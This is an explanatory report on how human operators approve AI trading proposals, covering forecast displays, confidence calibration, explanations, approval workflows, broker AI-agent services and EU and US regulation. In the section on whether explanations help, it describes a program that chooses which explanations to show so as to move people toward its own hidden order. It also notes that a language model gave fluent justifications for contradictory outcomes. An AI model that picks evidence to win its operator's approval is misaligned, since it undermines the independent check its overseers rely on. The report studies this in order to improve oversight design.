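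The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the ranges, because every player saw the single-value forecasts first. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, point out that people often stick to a decision they have already made, which would make the ranges look less useful than they are. But a second look can improve a decision even without new information. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers therefore had each player decide from one type of forecast at a time, with the two types in random order. The ranges might also help a company whose traders work in shifts get more consistent decisions. In the first game, the spread of the middle half of players' final balances was about a third narrower with the percentile lines.

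Some players misread the lines. In one case the lines showed little uncertainty, and players wrongly concluded that no shutdown would happen and sold everything. Probabilities can also be hard to read from the graphs. In an example from Möhrlen and colleagues, the 80th and 90th percentiles of wind speed pointed to a shutdown, which suggests a risk of 20% to 30%. On the power graph, output dropped on the 10th to 40th percentile lines, which suggests a risk of at least 40%. The graphs can differ because turbines also react to gusts and may stop at average wind speeds below the 25 metres per second marked on the display. Since the break-even risk is one third, a player could justify selling everything based on the wind graph and selling half based on the power graph.

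### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction, for example that a share price will rise. The score is calibrated if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) built a model that takes an image of a share's price chart and gives probabilities for three outcomes over the next five trading days: a rise of more than 2%, a fall of more than 2%, or something in between. For companies that were not in its training data, the outcome with the highest probability was correct 47% of the time. A confidence score reflects only the model's input, so this model's scores would not respond to a profit warning until the share price had moved.

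A calibrated confidence score helps an operator decide which proposals to check most carefully. But many models are overconfident, and *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 rounds, participants briefly saw a cloud of coloured dots. An AI then said which colour was more common and showed its confidence score, and the participant judged whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning from the feedback what the score meant. Each of the 200 participants played one of four versions of the task, and the AI was right half the time in every version.

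| AI's confidence | Displayed score above which the AI was probably right | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | None: it was probably right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within a few minutes, but found it much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that version, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. A trading model could have this fault, for instance if it learned from a long rise in prices and became most confident just before the rise ended.

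Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the participant's own estimate that the AI is right, then

*log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))*

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the score. At a displayed confidence of 50%, the last term is zero and only *b* matters. In the overconfident version, *b* started at about 0.62, so participants read a displayed 50% as roughly a 65% chance of being right. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9, and they read the same 50% as about a 13% chance.

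After each round, *b* changes by a learning rate times the prediction error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. Someone who gave the AI a 90% chance of being right and then saw it fail has an error of −0.9. At the estimated learning rate of 0.46 for such failures, *b* drops by 0.41. The change in *w* also depends on how far the displayed score was from 50%, so people learn the most about how to read the scale from confident predictions.

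Traders would probably learn more slowly. A day-ahead bidder sees one result a day and would need seven weeks to see 50, by which time the market may have changed. The score in the experiment was also unusually informative, since someone who interpreted it perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. In trading, a good bet can lose money, so each result is weaker evidence of whether the model's confidence was justified. A desk that keeps records can compare past scores with outcomes and correct the displayed number, so that its operators don't have to learn the correction themselves.

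### Models that people can read

An operator can see the reasons for a program's output if the model behind it is simple enough to read. In *Towards a paradigm of explainable AI applied in energy meteorology*, Parginos, Kariniotakis and colleagues (2023) note that software for selling wind and solar power may use as many as 12 forecasting models and then an optimisation program. They replace all of these with one equation, found by symbolic regression. The search starts with random formulas and calculates the imbalance charges the producer would have paid using each one. It keeps the best formulas, produces new ones from them and repeats until one is good enough or a set number of rounds is over.

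Bessa reports a test on four 2-megawatt wind turbines in France, from March 2019 to May 2020. The reference strategy, the quantile bid, earned about €975,000. A single readable formula for all conditions earned 7.06% (about €69,000) less, and separate formulas for low, medium and high wind earned 2.11% (about €21,000) less. Perfect knowledge of the future would have earned 7.15% more than the reference, a gain about the same size as the single formula's shortfall.

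That formula sets the bid in megawatts at 0.11 times the forecast wind speed in metres per second. An operator can quickly see that at 25 metres per second it would bid 2.75 megawatts from a 2-megawatt turbine that may be about to shut down. Nobody could find such a fault by reading the weights of a neural network. The three separate formulas also use temperature and cloud cover, so they take longer to understand, but they recovered about 70% of the money that the single formula lost.

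Readability may not account for all of these losses. The reference bid depended on the costs of a surplus and a shortfall, whereas the displayed formulas take only weather as input, and a readable formula that included those costs might have done better. Parginos and colleagues also say the simpler system is easier for decision-makers to trust, but they report no test of this with traders. Even a trader who fully understands the formula doesn't know whether 0.11 will be the right number next winter.

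### Explanations added afterwards

For most complex models, a separate program computes the explanation after the prediction. A common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts a power price of €50 with no information about the day, €42 with only the wind forecast, €55 with only the demand forecast, and €46 with both. Adding the wind forecast lowers the prediction by €8 if it comes first and by €9 if it comes after demand, so SHAP assigns wind the average, −€8.50. The same calculation gives demand +€4.50, and the two add up to the €4 drop from €50 to €46.

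An operator who knows the wind forecast is out of date can see from this that the price prediction depends heavily on it. But SHAP values describe the model, not the market, so if the model has learned a connection that doesn't exist, the SHAP values will still correctly show how much that connection contributed to the prediction.

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read and even less tied to the calculation. Fukuchi and Yamada gave price charts to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked it to justify a rise, a fall and no big move in two sentences each. It did so for every chart. At least two of the three explanations had to be wrong, so a plausible reason for an outcome was no evidence that it would happen.

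*The Trader's Trinity*, a thesis written with the manufacturer Danfoss, puts several of these methods on one dashboard for buyers and traders of Nordic electricity. The dashboard includes SHAP values and a debate in which language models argue for optimistic, pessimistic and neutral views of a trade before another model recommends what to do. The debate may raise a point that a one-sided explanation would leave out, but all the debaters start from the same forecasts and share any error in them. The thesis tests the forecasts at length but reports no test of whether the explanations help traders.

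### Whether explanations help people reject bad proposals

In several experiments, explanations made people accept more bad proposals as well as more good ones, although they are meant to help people rely on a system only when they should. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* found that explanations made people agree more often with a language model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. The explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

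Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the technical details. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, even though it was no more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations, which the researchers varied separately, raised accuracy by leading people to accept more correct advice, but did not help them reject wrong advice.

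Accuracy can improve in this way just because the AI is usually right. Suppose that 75 of 100 proposed trades are good. An operator who accepts 60% of the good trades and 60% of the bad ones makes 55 correct decisions: 45 good trades accepted and 10 bad ones rejected. If an explanation raises both rates to 80%, the operator makes 65 correct decisions without getting any better at telling good trades from bad. If only 40 of the 100 trades are good, the same change lowers the number of correct decisions from 48 to 44. The explanations would therefore look helpful in a trial held while the system was performing well, but would reduce accuracy once most of its proposed trades were bad.

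Fukuchi and Yamada's experiment is closer to trading. Participants traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days with three million virtual yen. Each day they entered an order, saw the model's prediction with or without explanations, and entered a final order. One group traded through a period when the model was right 75% of the time, and another through a period when it was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. In all, 242 people finished.

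In the accurate period, people who saw explanations only for the most likely outcome earned more than people who saw explanations for all three. In the inaccurate period, people who saw explanations for all three did best. Seeing all three seems to have made people rely less on the model, which helped only when the model was inaccurate. But even in the inaccurate period, people who saw explanations only for the most likely outcome did better than people who saw none, so these explanations did not simply make people follow a bad model. Everyone in a period traded the same share over the same 60 days, so the results might have been different with another price history.

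The researchers then built a program that chooses which explanations to show. It picks whichever of the 512 possible combinations of nine explanations it predicts will bring the person's order closest to the program's own order, which the person never sees. In the accurate period, people's orders moved towards the program's, and they generally earned more than with either fixed set of explanations. In the inaccurate period, the method did not bring their orders closer to the program's, and people earned less than those who saw every explanation. This kind of selection would be a serious problem on a trading desk whose operators are supposed to provide an independent check, because the program would be choosing the evidence most likely to get its order approved.

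Explanations don't always change what people do with their money. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, then showed them one of two AI-generated recommendations. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the suggested amount. A short rationale made no detectable difference. The study didn't deliberately include a bad recommendation, so it can't show whether a rationale would help people reject one.

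None of these experiments included professional traders. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that most studies in the field used novices and many simulated the AI. Professionals know more about their market and might spot a weak reason that a novice would accept.

### Expected gain and loss

The expected gain is the expected profit described earlier, and CVaR can serve as the expected loss. With these figures, the operator doesn't have to do the arithmetic that players of the wind game had to do in their heads, and can easily spot a proposal that risks a large loss for a small gain.

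The expected payoff of a trade can differ from every possible outcome. With a 20% risk of a shutdown, selling the wind farm's full output has an expected payoff of 3,000, but the trade will either earn 5,000 or lose 5,000. A higher expected return may also only compensate for extra risk. Choi and colleagues' two recommendations led to portfolios that differed in expected return and volatility but had no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. A screen that showed only expected returns would have made one set of portfolios look better.

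The figure for the highest-ranked proposal is also likely to be too high. Suppose that ten bids would each earn €100 on average, and that the program's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of €20. The highest of the ten estimates will average about €131. The program ranks that bid first because its error was large and positive, so the operator sees an estimated gain that is about €31 too high on average. Backtests can inflate gains in the same way.

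An operator who disagrees with the forecast can do little with an expected payoff of 3,000, because the number already includes the program's estimate of the risk. Displaying the break-even probability as well would help. In the wind game, the screen would then show that selling everything pays more only if the risk of a shutdown is below 33%, and that the forecast risk is 20%. An operator who has heard from the site that the turbines are stopping earlier than usual would only have to judge whether that raises the risk above 33%.

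## From proposal to order: how the approval step works

When an operator clicks "approve", the status of a stored proposal changes, and software must then turn the proposal into an order and send it. *Trade Approvals*, the guide to a small open-source trading system, gives a simple example. At 09:34 on 12 March 2026, a machine-learning strategy proposes buying 15 Apple shares for at most $178.45 each, or $2,677 in total. The system marks the order "pending approval" and waits for its owner to decide. Professional software is more elaborate, but it has to solve the same problems.

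### The states of a proposal

The program creates the proposal and records the time so that the operator can tell how old it is. It then fixes the account, security, direction, quantity, order type and price limit, so that the operator approves one exact order. If the quantity were left open, the program would choose the size of the trade after the operator had approved it.

Language models make this stage harder because they fill in whatever an instruction leaves out. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange whose customers can let AI assistants trade for them, warns that weaker models may order the wrong product. For example, a customer who wants to buy ether with USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, might get an order priced in ordinary dollars.

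Next, the program checks the order against the portfolio's limits. The open-source system does this only after approval, so its owner can study an order and approve it before learning that it would take one position above 5% of the portfolio. Checking before the order is displayed avoids this wasted effort, but the program still has to check again after approval. Suppose Apple already makes up 4% of the portfolio and two pending orders would each add 0.8 percentage points. Either order alone is within the limit, but together they would take the position to 5.6%. The law also requires many trading firms to run these checks before sending an order.

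The screen should then show the order's actual parameters. Holloran (2026), writing about AI agents in general in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, warns against relying on the model's own account of what it is about to do, since the same model chose the action. A screen that reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" reveals an error that a fluent sentence about helping a customer would hide. Similarly, if a trading order were for 1,500 shares when the operator expected 15, a total cost computed from the order itself would reveal the mistake.

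The operator can now accept the proposal, change it, reject it or do nothing. A change creates a new proposal, so the system has to repeat the limit checks. If the operator rejects the proposal, a short reason helps the program correct it instead of repeating it. If the operator accepts it, the system should confirm when executing the order that the operator is authorized to place it. Without that check, a junior trader could approve a queued order too large for them to place directly.

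Minutes or hours may have passed by then, so the system should also compare the current price with the one the operator saw. The Apple order's price limit gives only partial protection. If the shares rise to $185, the order stays unfilled. If they fall to $165 on bad news, it fills immediately, and the owner has bought shares the strategy chose before the news. An old limit order to buy tends to fill when the reasons for it have weakened. A market order, which accepts the best available price, would fill in both cases.

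A tolerance in both directions prevents an order from going through on an old approval after the price has moved too far. If the shares were trading at $178.45 when the owner approved the order, a tolerance of 0.5% would keep the approval valid between $177.56 and $179.34. Outside that range, the proposal would go back to the owner with the new price. The open-source guide lists limit checks after approval but no price check.

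The system must send the order only once. If the connection drops before the broker replies, the order may or may not have gone through, and sending it again could buy 30 shares instead of 15. Coinbase tells agents to give every order its own identifier. If an agent sends the same identifier twice, Coinbase returns the existing order instead of creating another. But agents are not allowed to supply an identifier for international derivatives, so after an uncertain result they have to check the orders and fills before trying again. Coinbase also notes that receiving an order number does not mean the order has filled.

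A log should record who approved which version of the proposal, at what price and when. The open-source system accepts approvals from other programs as well as from its own screen, so an entry marked "approved" does not prove that a person looked at the order. The system also logs rejected orders, which are needed to tell whether the operator's rejections saved money. The guide suggests comparing how the rejected and approved orders performed.

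### When nobody answers

If the operator is asleep or busy with other proposals and doesn't respond, an approval rule (level 5 of the automation scale) blocks the trade, while a veto rule (level 6) lets it through. Interactive Brokers uses the approval rule in its basic service for AI assistants. Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* describes a separate tab where the assistant's draft trades wait for the client, and Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* states that "instructions never become orders automatically".

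An approval rule also needs an expiry time. In the open-source system, pending orders never expire, so approving the Apple order next week would still send it. Meanwhile, the strategy may produce the same signal again and leave two copies waiting. The guide suggests that owners reject any order older than four hours. This works only if they remember, whereas the program could reject old orders automatically.

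Whether a veto rule makes money on unanswered proposals depends on how often they succeed. Suppose such a proposal gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*. Letting it go ahead earns, on average,

*p × G − (1 − p) × L*

while not trading earns nothing. The veto rule is therefore better when *p* is greater than *L / (G + L)*. If a good trade gains €100 and a bad one loses €300, more than 75% of the unanswered proposals have to be good. That share may be lower than the share among all proposals, because a sudden market shock can overwhelm the operator just when the model is least reliable. A lost notification causes a further problem, since the system would interpret the operator's silence as consent to a trade the operator never saw.

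Doing nothing can also be the riskier choice. If the proposal is to sell a position that is losing money, an approval rule lets the loss grow until somebody answers. Coinbase's spending limits cap new orders but never block cancelling an order, closing a position or the stop-loss attached to an order. A desk could similarly require approval for proposals that add risk and let those that reduce it go ahead unless somebody vetoes them.

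### When approval becomes slow or nominal

Suppose a signal's expected gain halves every 30 minutes as other traders act on the same information. The share left after *t* minutes is

*(1/2)^(t/30)*

so an hour's delay leaves a quarter of the gain. If the trade has an expected gain of €100 at the start and costs €20 in fees, it stops being worth making after about 70 minutes.

The open-source guide recommends reviewing pending orders once or twice a day. If an order's expected gain halved every 30 minutes, an order that waited the full four hours the guide allows would keep only 0.4% of that gain. If the gain halved every five days, the order would lose about 2% over the same wait. A sensible expiry time therefore depends on how quickly the signal decays.

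Veto rules also cause delay, because the operator needs time to object. If a trade's expected gain halves every 30 minutes, a ten-minute veto period costs 21% of that gain on every trade, even when nobody reads the proposal. An operator who approves within a minute gives up only about 2%.

Delays also add up over a list of proposals. An operator who spends two minutes on each proposal needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to get through 200. If they all arrive when the market opens and their gains halve every 30 minutes, the 15th has lost half of its gain by the time the operator finishes it. Over the whole list, only about 11% of the expected gain remains.

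An operator who spent six seconds on each proposal would finish in 20 minutes and keep about 80% of the gain. But six seconds is barely enough to read the share's name and the quantity, so the approval would be nominal. Careful review would stop some bad trades, but to earn as much as clicking through the list, it would have to make the list more than seven times as valuable.

Even if the operator has enough time in total, proposals can wait a long time when they arrive unevenly. Suppose a desk works around the clock, every review takes two minutes and proposals arrive at random. If *ρ* is the share of the time that the operator is busy, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts, in minutes, as

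*ρ / (1 − ρ)*

With 25 proposals an hour, the operator is busy for 50 minutes of each hour and the average wait is 5 minutes. With 28, the operator is busy for 56 minutes and the average wait almost triples, to 14 minutes.

Holloran argues that vague approval requests, made forty times a day, train people to click without reading, and that this is worse than not asking because the record shows that a human signed off. This is a developer's judgement, not a measurement. Holloran recommends asking only when a mistake would be serious, which includes any movement of money. Every trade moves money, so a trading desk would have to set its threshold by size or risk. Reviewing only the 20 riskiest of the 200 proposals would take the operator 40 minutes.

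### What one approval can cover

An operator can also make fewer decisions by approving trades in batches, which make the trades' combined effect visible. Ten purchases of 1% of the portfolio may each look harmless while together putting 10% of it into one industry. But a bad order is easier to miss in a batch, and rejecting it can affect the others. If the batch sells one stock to buy another, rejecting the sale leaves no cash for the purchase, so the program has to recalculate the batch and show it again.

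Approving a strategy means approving a rule, and some rules leave more decisions to the AI assistant than others. One sample instruction in Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* is to close any stock position that falls 15% below what the client paid, so the client knows what trade will follow and when. Another is to manage a list of the top ten AI-themed stocks and refresh it weekly, which leaves the assistant to decide which companies belong on the list.

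Even a precise rule can lead an agent to trade more than the operator expected. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a support page from a US broker, gives the example of buying $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. This rule doesn't cap total spending, so if the price fell 2% on each of 20 days and the agent bought at the end of each day, it would spend $2,000 on shares worth about $1,660 after the last purchase.

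With a spending limit, the operator sets an amount and leaves the choice of trades to the agent. Coinbase lets customers cap the value of each order and the total value of all orders in the past 24 hours. A limit of zero pauses the agent's orders, but there is no limit by default. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so a market order can cost more than the estimate.

A spending limit only loosely limits losses. With a cap of $5,000 per 24 hours, an agent that lost 1% on everything it bought could lose $50 a day, or $1,500 in 30 days, without exceeding the cap. Coinbase therefore advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it with only what they are willing to risk. A separate portfolio works for ordinary cryptocurrency purchases but not for US futures, which customers can trade only from their default portfolio.

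### Batteries and investment firms

People control battery bidding mostly through settings and overrides. In Energy-Storage.news' *Ascend Analytics on combining AI trading with human insight*, Michael Huisenga describes SmartBidder, software that submits bids for batteries in US power markets. The battery owner's traders, or analysts at Ascend, adjust the software's parameters to keep risk within the owner's tolerance. They can also set how full the battery must be at a certain time, or replace the software's bids. Huisenga says they override bids "during select periods", which suggests the software's bids normally go ahead unless someone steps in.

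Huisenga gives one example from Texas in which overriding helps and one in which it hurt. The forecasting models sometimes miss price spikes on winter mornings, and a trader who sees one coming can make sure the battery is charged by 6 a.m. During winter storm Fern, however, many traders held back from the day-ahead market because they expected higher prices in real time. On some key days the models correctly forecast that day-ahead prices would be higher, and teams that left the bids alone earned more. Huisenga, who sells the product, thinks human input probably adds 5–10% to performance, but says Ascend has not been able to measure this easily because people help calibrate every battery it manages.

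Sury writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the dashboards at the hedge fund Bridgewater require a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade. At Man Group, an AI system drafts the reasons for trades and flags anomalies in data. D.E. Shaw lets individual desks build their own tools, while a central team enforces rules on using models and logging prompts. Sury, a finance professor describing these firms from outside, gives no figures for how many trades managers see or reject. Managers who must sign off could be reviewing trades carefully or approving them within seconds.

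### AI assistants in customers' accounts

In 2026, several brokers and exchanges began to let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade for their customers. The customer is the operator in each case. The services mostly use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an assistant use another company's software. Robinhood (2026) launched its service in May, and Coinbase and Scalable Capital (2026), a German bank, opened theirs over the summer. Interactive Brokers (2026) has a service in which clients submit every order themselves, and in October it added an autonomous mode.

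| Service | What the customer approves | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, official ChatGPT plugin | Each order, on a confirmation card | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours |
| Coinbase, custom ChatGPT connection | Access at the start, then whatever the assistant asks about | The same optional caps |
| Scalable Capital | Each order and savings plan | A chosen access level; no deposits or withdrawals |
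| Interactive Brokers, Review & Approve | Each order, which the client submits | The account data the client has opened to the assistant |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | The criteria for trading | Cash in a separate partition; no margin trading or short selling |
| Robinhood's own agents | Each trade, by default | Money in a separate account |

At Coinbase, how a customer connects can determine whether there is an approval step. The official ChatGPT plugin, available to US customers, shows a Coinbase confirmation card before each order, but a custom connection does not. In Coinbase's tests of custom connections, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. A confirmation that depends on the assistant's behaviour could therefore disappear when the customer switches models. The spending limits are more dependable because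 Coinbase enforces them on its own servers, where neither the agent nor the customer's prompt can change them.

Robinhood's approvals also depend on the type of agent. For the broker's own agents, approvals are on by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for these agents, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. For outside agents, Finder reports that approvals are still rolling out and not all customers have them. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. Capital.com, another trading platform, requires a preview and confirmation for every order from an assistant (Financial IT, 2026).

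Before each securities trade, Scalable Capital gives the customer information about the trade's costs or a summary of the product. As part of the approval, the customer must explicitly confirm this document, which has its own reference. According to Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing*, the customer also chooses whether the assistant gets read-only, restricted or full access.

Interactive Brokers clients must approve trades one at a time before they can let the assistant trade without approving each one. To qualify for this Autonomous Trading mode, a client must make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in the mode that requires approval. Those trades don't have to be profitable. The assistant then trades only with cash that the client has moved into the partition.

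In its risk disclosure, however, the company warns that clients who link an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", give it full control of the account without any limits. This seems to conflict with the partition, but it makes sense for an agent that operates the website as the client would, since that agent could press the submit button itself. Clients can revoke an assistant's access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel its pending or partially filled orders, so a client who wants to stop trading has to check for those separately.

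## What the law makes of a human approval

In the European Union, a firm whose traders approve every order usually faces the same regulation as a firm whose software trades alone. If a program has set an order's price, quantity or timing, supervisors count the order as algorithmic trading even if a person approved it, and the firm remains responsible. US regulators also apply their existing rules with or without an approval step, but it is unsettled who is responsible for a bad trade by a private investor's AI agent.

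### When an approved order counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, defines trading in financial instruments as algorithmic if a computer program automatically sets individual order parameters "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that the definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, confirm them, process them without setting any parameter, or handle completed trades.

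ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, considers trading algorithmic when an algorithm sets some of the parameters, even if a trader must authorise one or more orders before they go to the market. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published on 26 February, ESMA writes that this authorisation "does not negate the fact" that an algorithm set those parameters. It excludes only trading in which people determine all the parameters. ESMA therefore rejects the argument, which a bank could make, that a trader who reads and approves every order is intervening more than a little.

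Binding law supports ESMA's reading. Under Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which supplements MiFID II, human intervention is limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders according to preset parameters. A system that makes such decisions at one stage therefore meets this test even if a person does the work at another. The weakness of ESMA's reading is that the words "limited or no human intervention" then exclude almost nothing. A court could give those words more weight, since ESMA (2026) describes its briefing as non-binding. But national supervisors are likely to use the briefing in their inspections, so a firm that relied on a narrower definition would be taking a risk.

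The table applies ESMA's reading to several designs. The briefing directly covers the alert, the approved order, the split order and the two routers, and the other two answers follow from its rule.

| What the program does | What the person does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a trader to an opportunity | Decides every detail and enters the order | No |
| Proposes 15 shares at no more than $178.45 | Approves the order | Yes |
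| Proposes the same order | Changes 15 shares to 10 and approves | Yes, because the program set the price |
| Lists three complete orders | Picks one | Yes |
| Splits an order for 200,000 shares into small ones | Writes the original order | Yes |
| Sends an order to an exchange and sets nothing else | Writes the order | No |
| Chooses the exchange and also sets the timing | Writes the rest of the order | Yes |

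An accept-or-reject screen therefore almost always falls under the rules, because the program has already filled in the order that the person is asked to accept. Offering a longer list of options doesn't change this, because the program determined the parameters of every order on the list.

The rules are less clear when a program displays a complete order and the trader retypes it into another system. ESMA exempts algorithms that "only serve to inform a trader of a particular investment opportunity", but a program that also gives the price and quantity does more than that. If retyping were enough to escape the rules, a firm could avoid them by replacing its approval button with manual entry.

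The definition covers only financial instruments, such as shares, bonds and derivatives. A hydropower producer's day-ahead bid is normally a sale of physical electricity, so it falls outside MiFID II. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that algorithmic trading in wholesale energy may instead come under REMIT II, the EU's regulation on energy market abuse.

### What the firm then has to do

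A firm engaged in algorithmic trading must follow the technical standards known as RTS 6, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). These standards require human approval, mainly of the algorithm. A person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it, and the firm must also test it. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt a firm to consider retesting, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change.

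Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. ESMA concludes that a firm using AI must be able to explain how the AI affects the algorithm's decisions. Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its approval framework and its compliance with the rules.

RTS 6 also requires limits that apply before an order reaches the market. They cover the order's price, value and volume, the number of messages the firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat without human intervention. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. If a desk sets a soft block at €4 million and a hard block at €5 million, an operator can approve a €4.5 million order after dealing with the warning, but can't approve a €6 million order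 or split it into two smaller ones to get around the limit.

Under RTS 6, a firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it, so a second trader's agreement is not enough.

The crash in Nordic share prices on 2 May 2022, which led to ESMA's review of these controls, shows why a warning alone can fail. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up alert without scrolling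 down to read all its warnings. ESMA now recommends that dismissing a soft block require active input, such as re-entering the order's details.

Limits on individual orders are not enough when a program splits a large order. To buy the 200,000 shares the fund manager approved, the program might send 400 orders of 500 shares each. If a fault kept it running, the 401st order would pass the same size limit as the first. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order and to each smaller one, and to check that the running total does not exceed the amount the manager approved.

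The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time while it trades. The head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent, and neither does the IT department, which lacks the power to challenge a trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. An operator who approves each order therefore does only part of the required monitoring, and even careful approval can't replace the independent check.

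Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation also requires the firm to have a stop function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. The cancellation requirement does not cover proposals still waiting for approval, which are not yet orders at a venue, so a well-designed system would freeze those proposals at the same time.

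A firm that does no algorithmic trading avoids most of these detailed requirements for testing, monitoring and documentation, but ESMA still expects it to have controls against erroneous orders.

### Who is responsible for the order

When an investment firm uses an algorithm from an outside supplier, ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The firm's contract can require the supplier to test the software or keep records, but it can't transfer that responsibility. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The rules make no exception for orders that the firm's traders approved.

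Responsibility is harder to assign when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. ESMA says the executing firm is then engaged in algorithmic trading and must comply with RTS 6. If both are investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading, both must comply. CMS considers it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA had only outsourced trading in mind. The answer could matter to European brokers that accept orders from customers' AI assistants, since ESMA's examples concern professional firms, not private customers who approve orders in a chat window.

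These rules determine which company answers to the regulator, but whether a client can recover losses depends on the contract and national law. In a dispute over losses, a record of the client's approval could help the broker show that it had permission to trade. It would not show that the client understood the order or that the broker had run the required checks.

### The AI Act's oversight rule does not cover trading

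Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This would be a demanding standard for an approval screen, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

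ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list, in Annex III, covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to DLA Piper. It also includes critical infrastructure, but for electricity this means safety components used in managing and operating the supply. A program that only calculates power bids would not normally count as a safety component. The EU reviews the list every year and could add trading later.

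The high-risk rules have also been delayed. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will not apply to ordinary trading systems unless the list in Annex III is changed to include them.

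A trading assistant that deals directly with private investors may still fall under the Act's transparency rules, which require that people be told they are interacting with an AI. For the approval step itself, the relevant EU law is RTS 6, which requires trained staff and a stop function but does not specifically address automation bias.

### US brokers and AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body with regulatory powers, oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists AI agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks that firms should consider. It also suggests that firms think about where to put a "human in the loop" and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. It doesn't specify which trades need approval, and FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements.

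FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a broker that uses AI must still keep records, treat customers fairly and run a reasonably designed system of supervision. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reports that firms are beginning to explore agents that devise strategies and execute trades with "varying levels of human oversight". Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that brokers and investment advisers who use agents without meaningful human review run a significant risk of breaking existing rules. Careful review can therefore help a firm comply, but approval does not exempt it from any of these duties. Similarly, the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear erroneous, even if a person has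 approved them.

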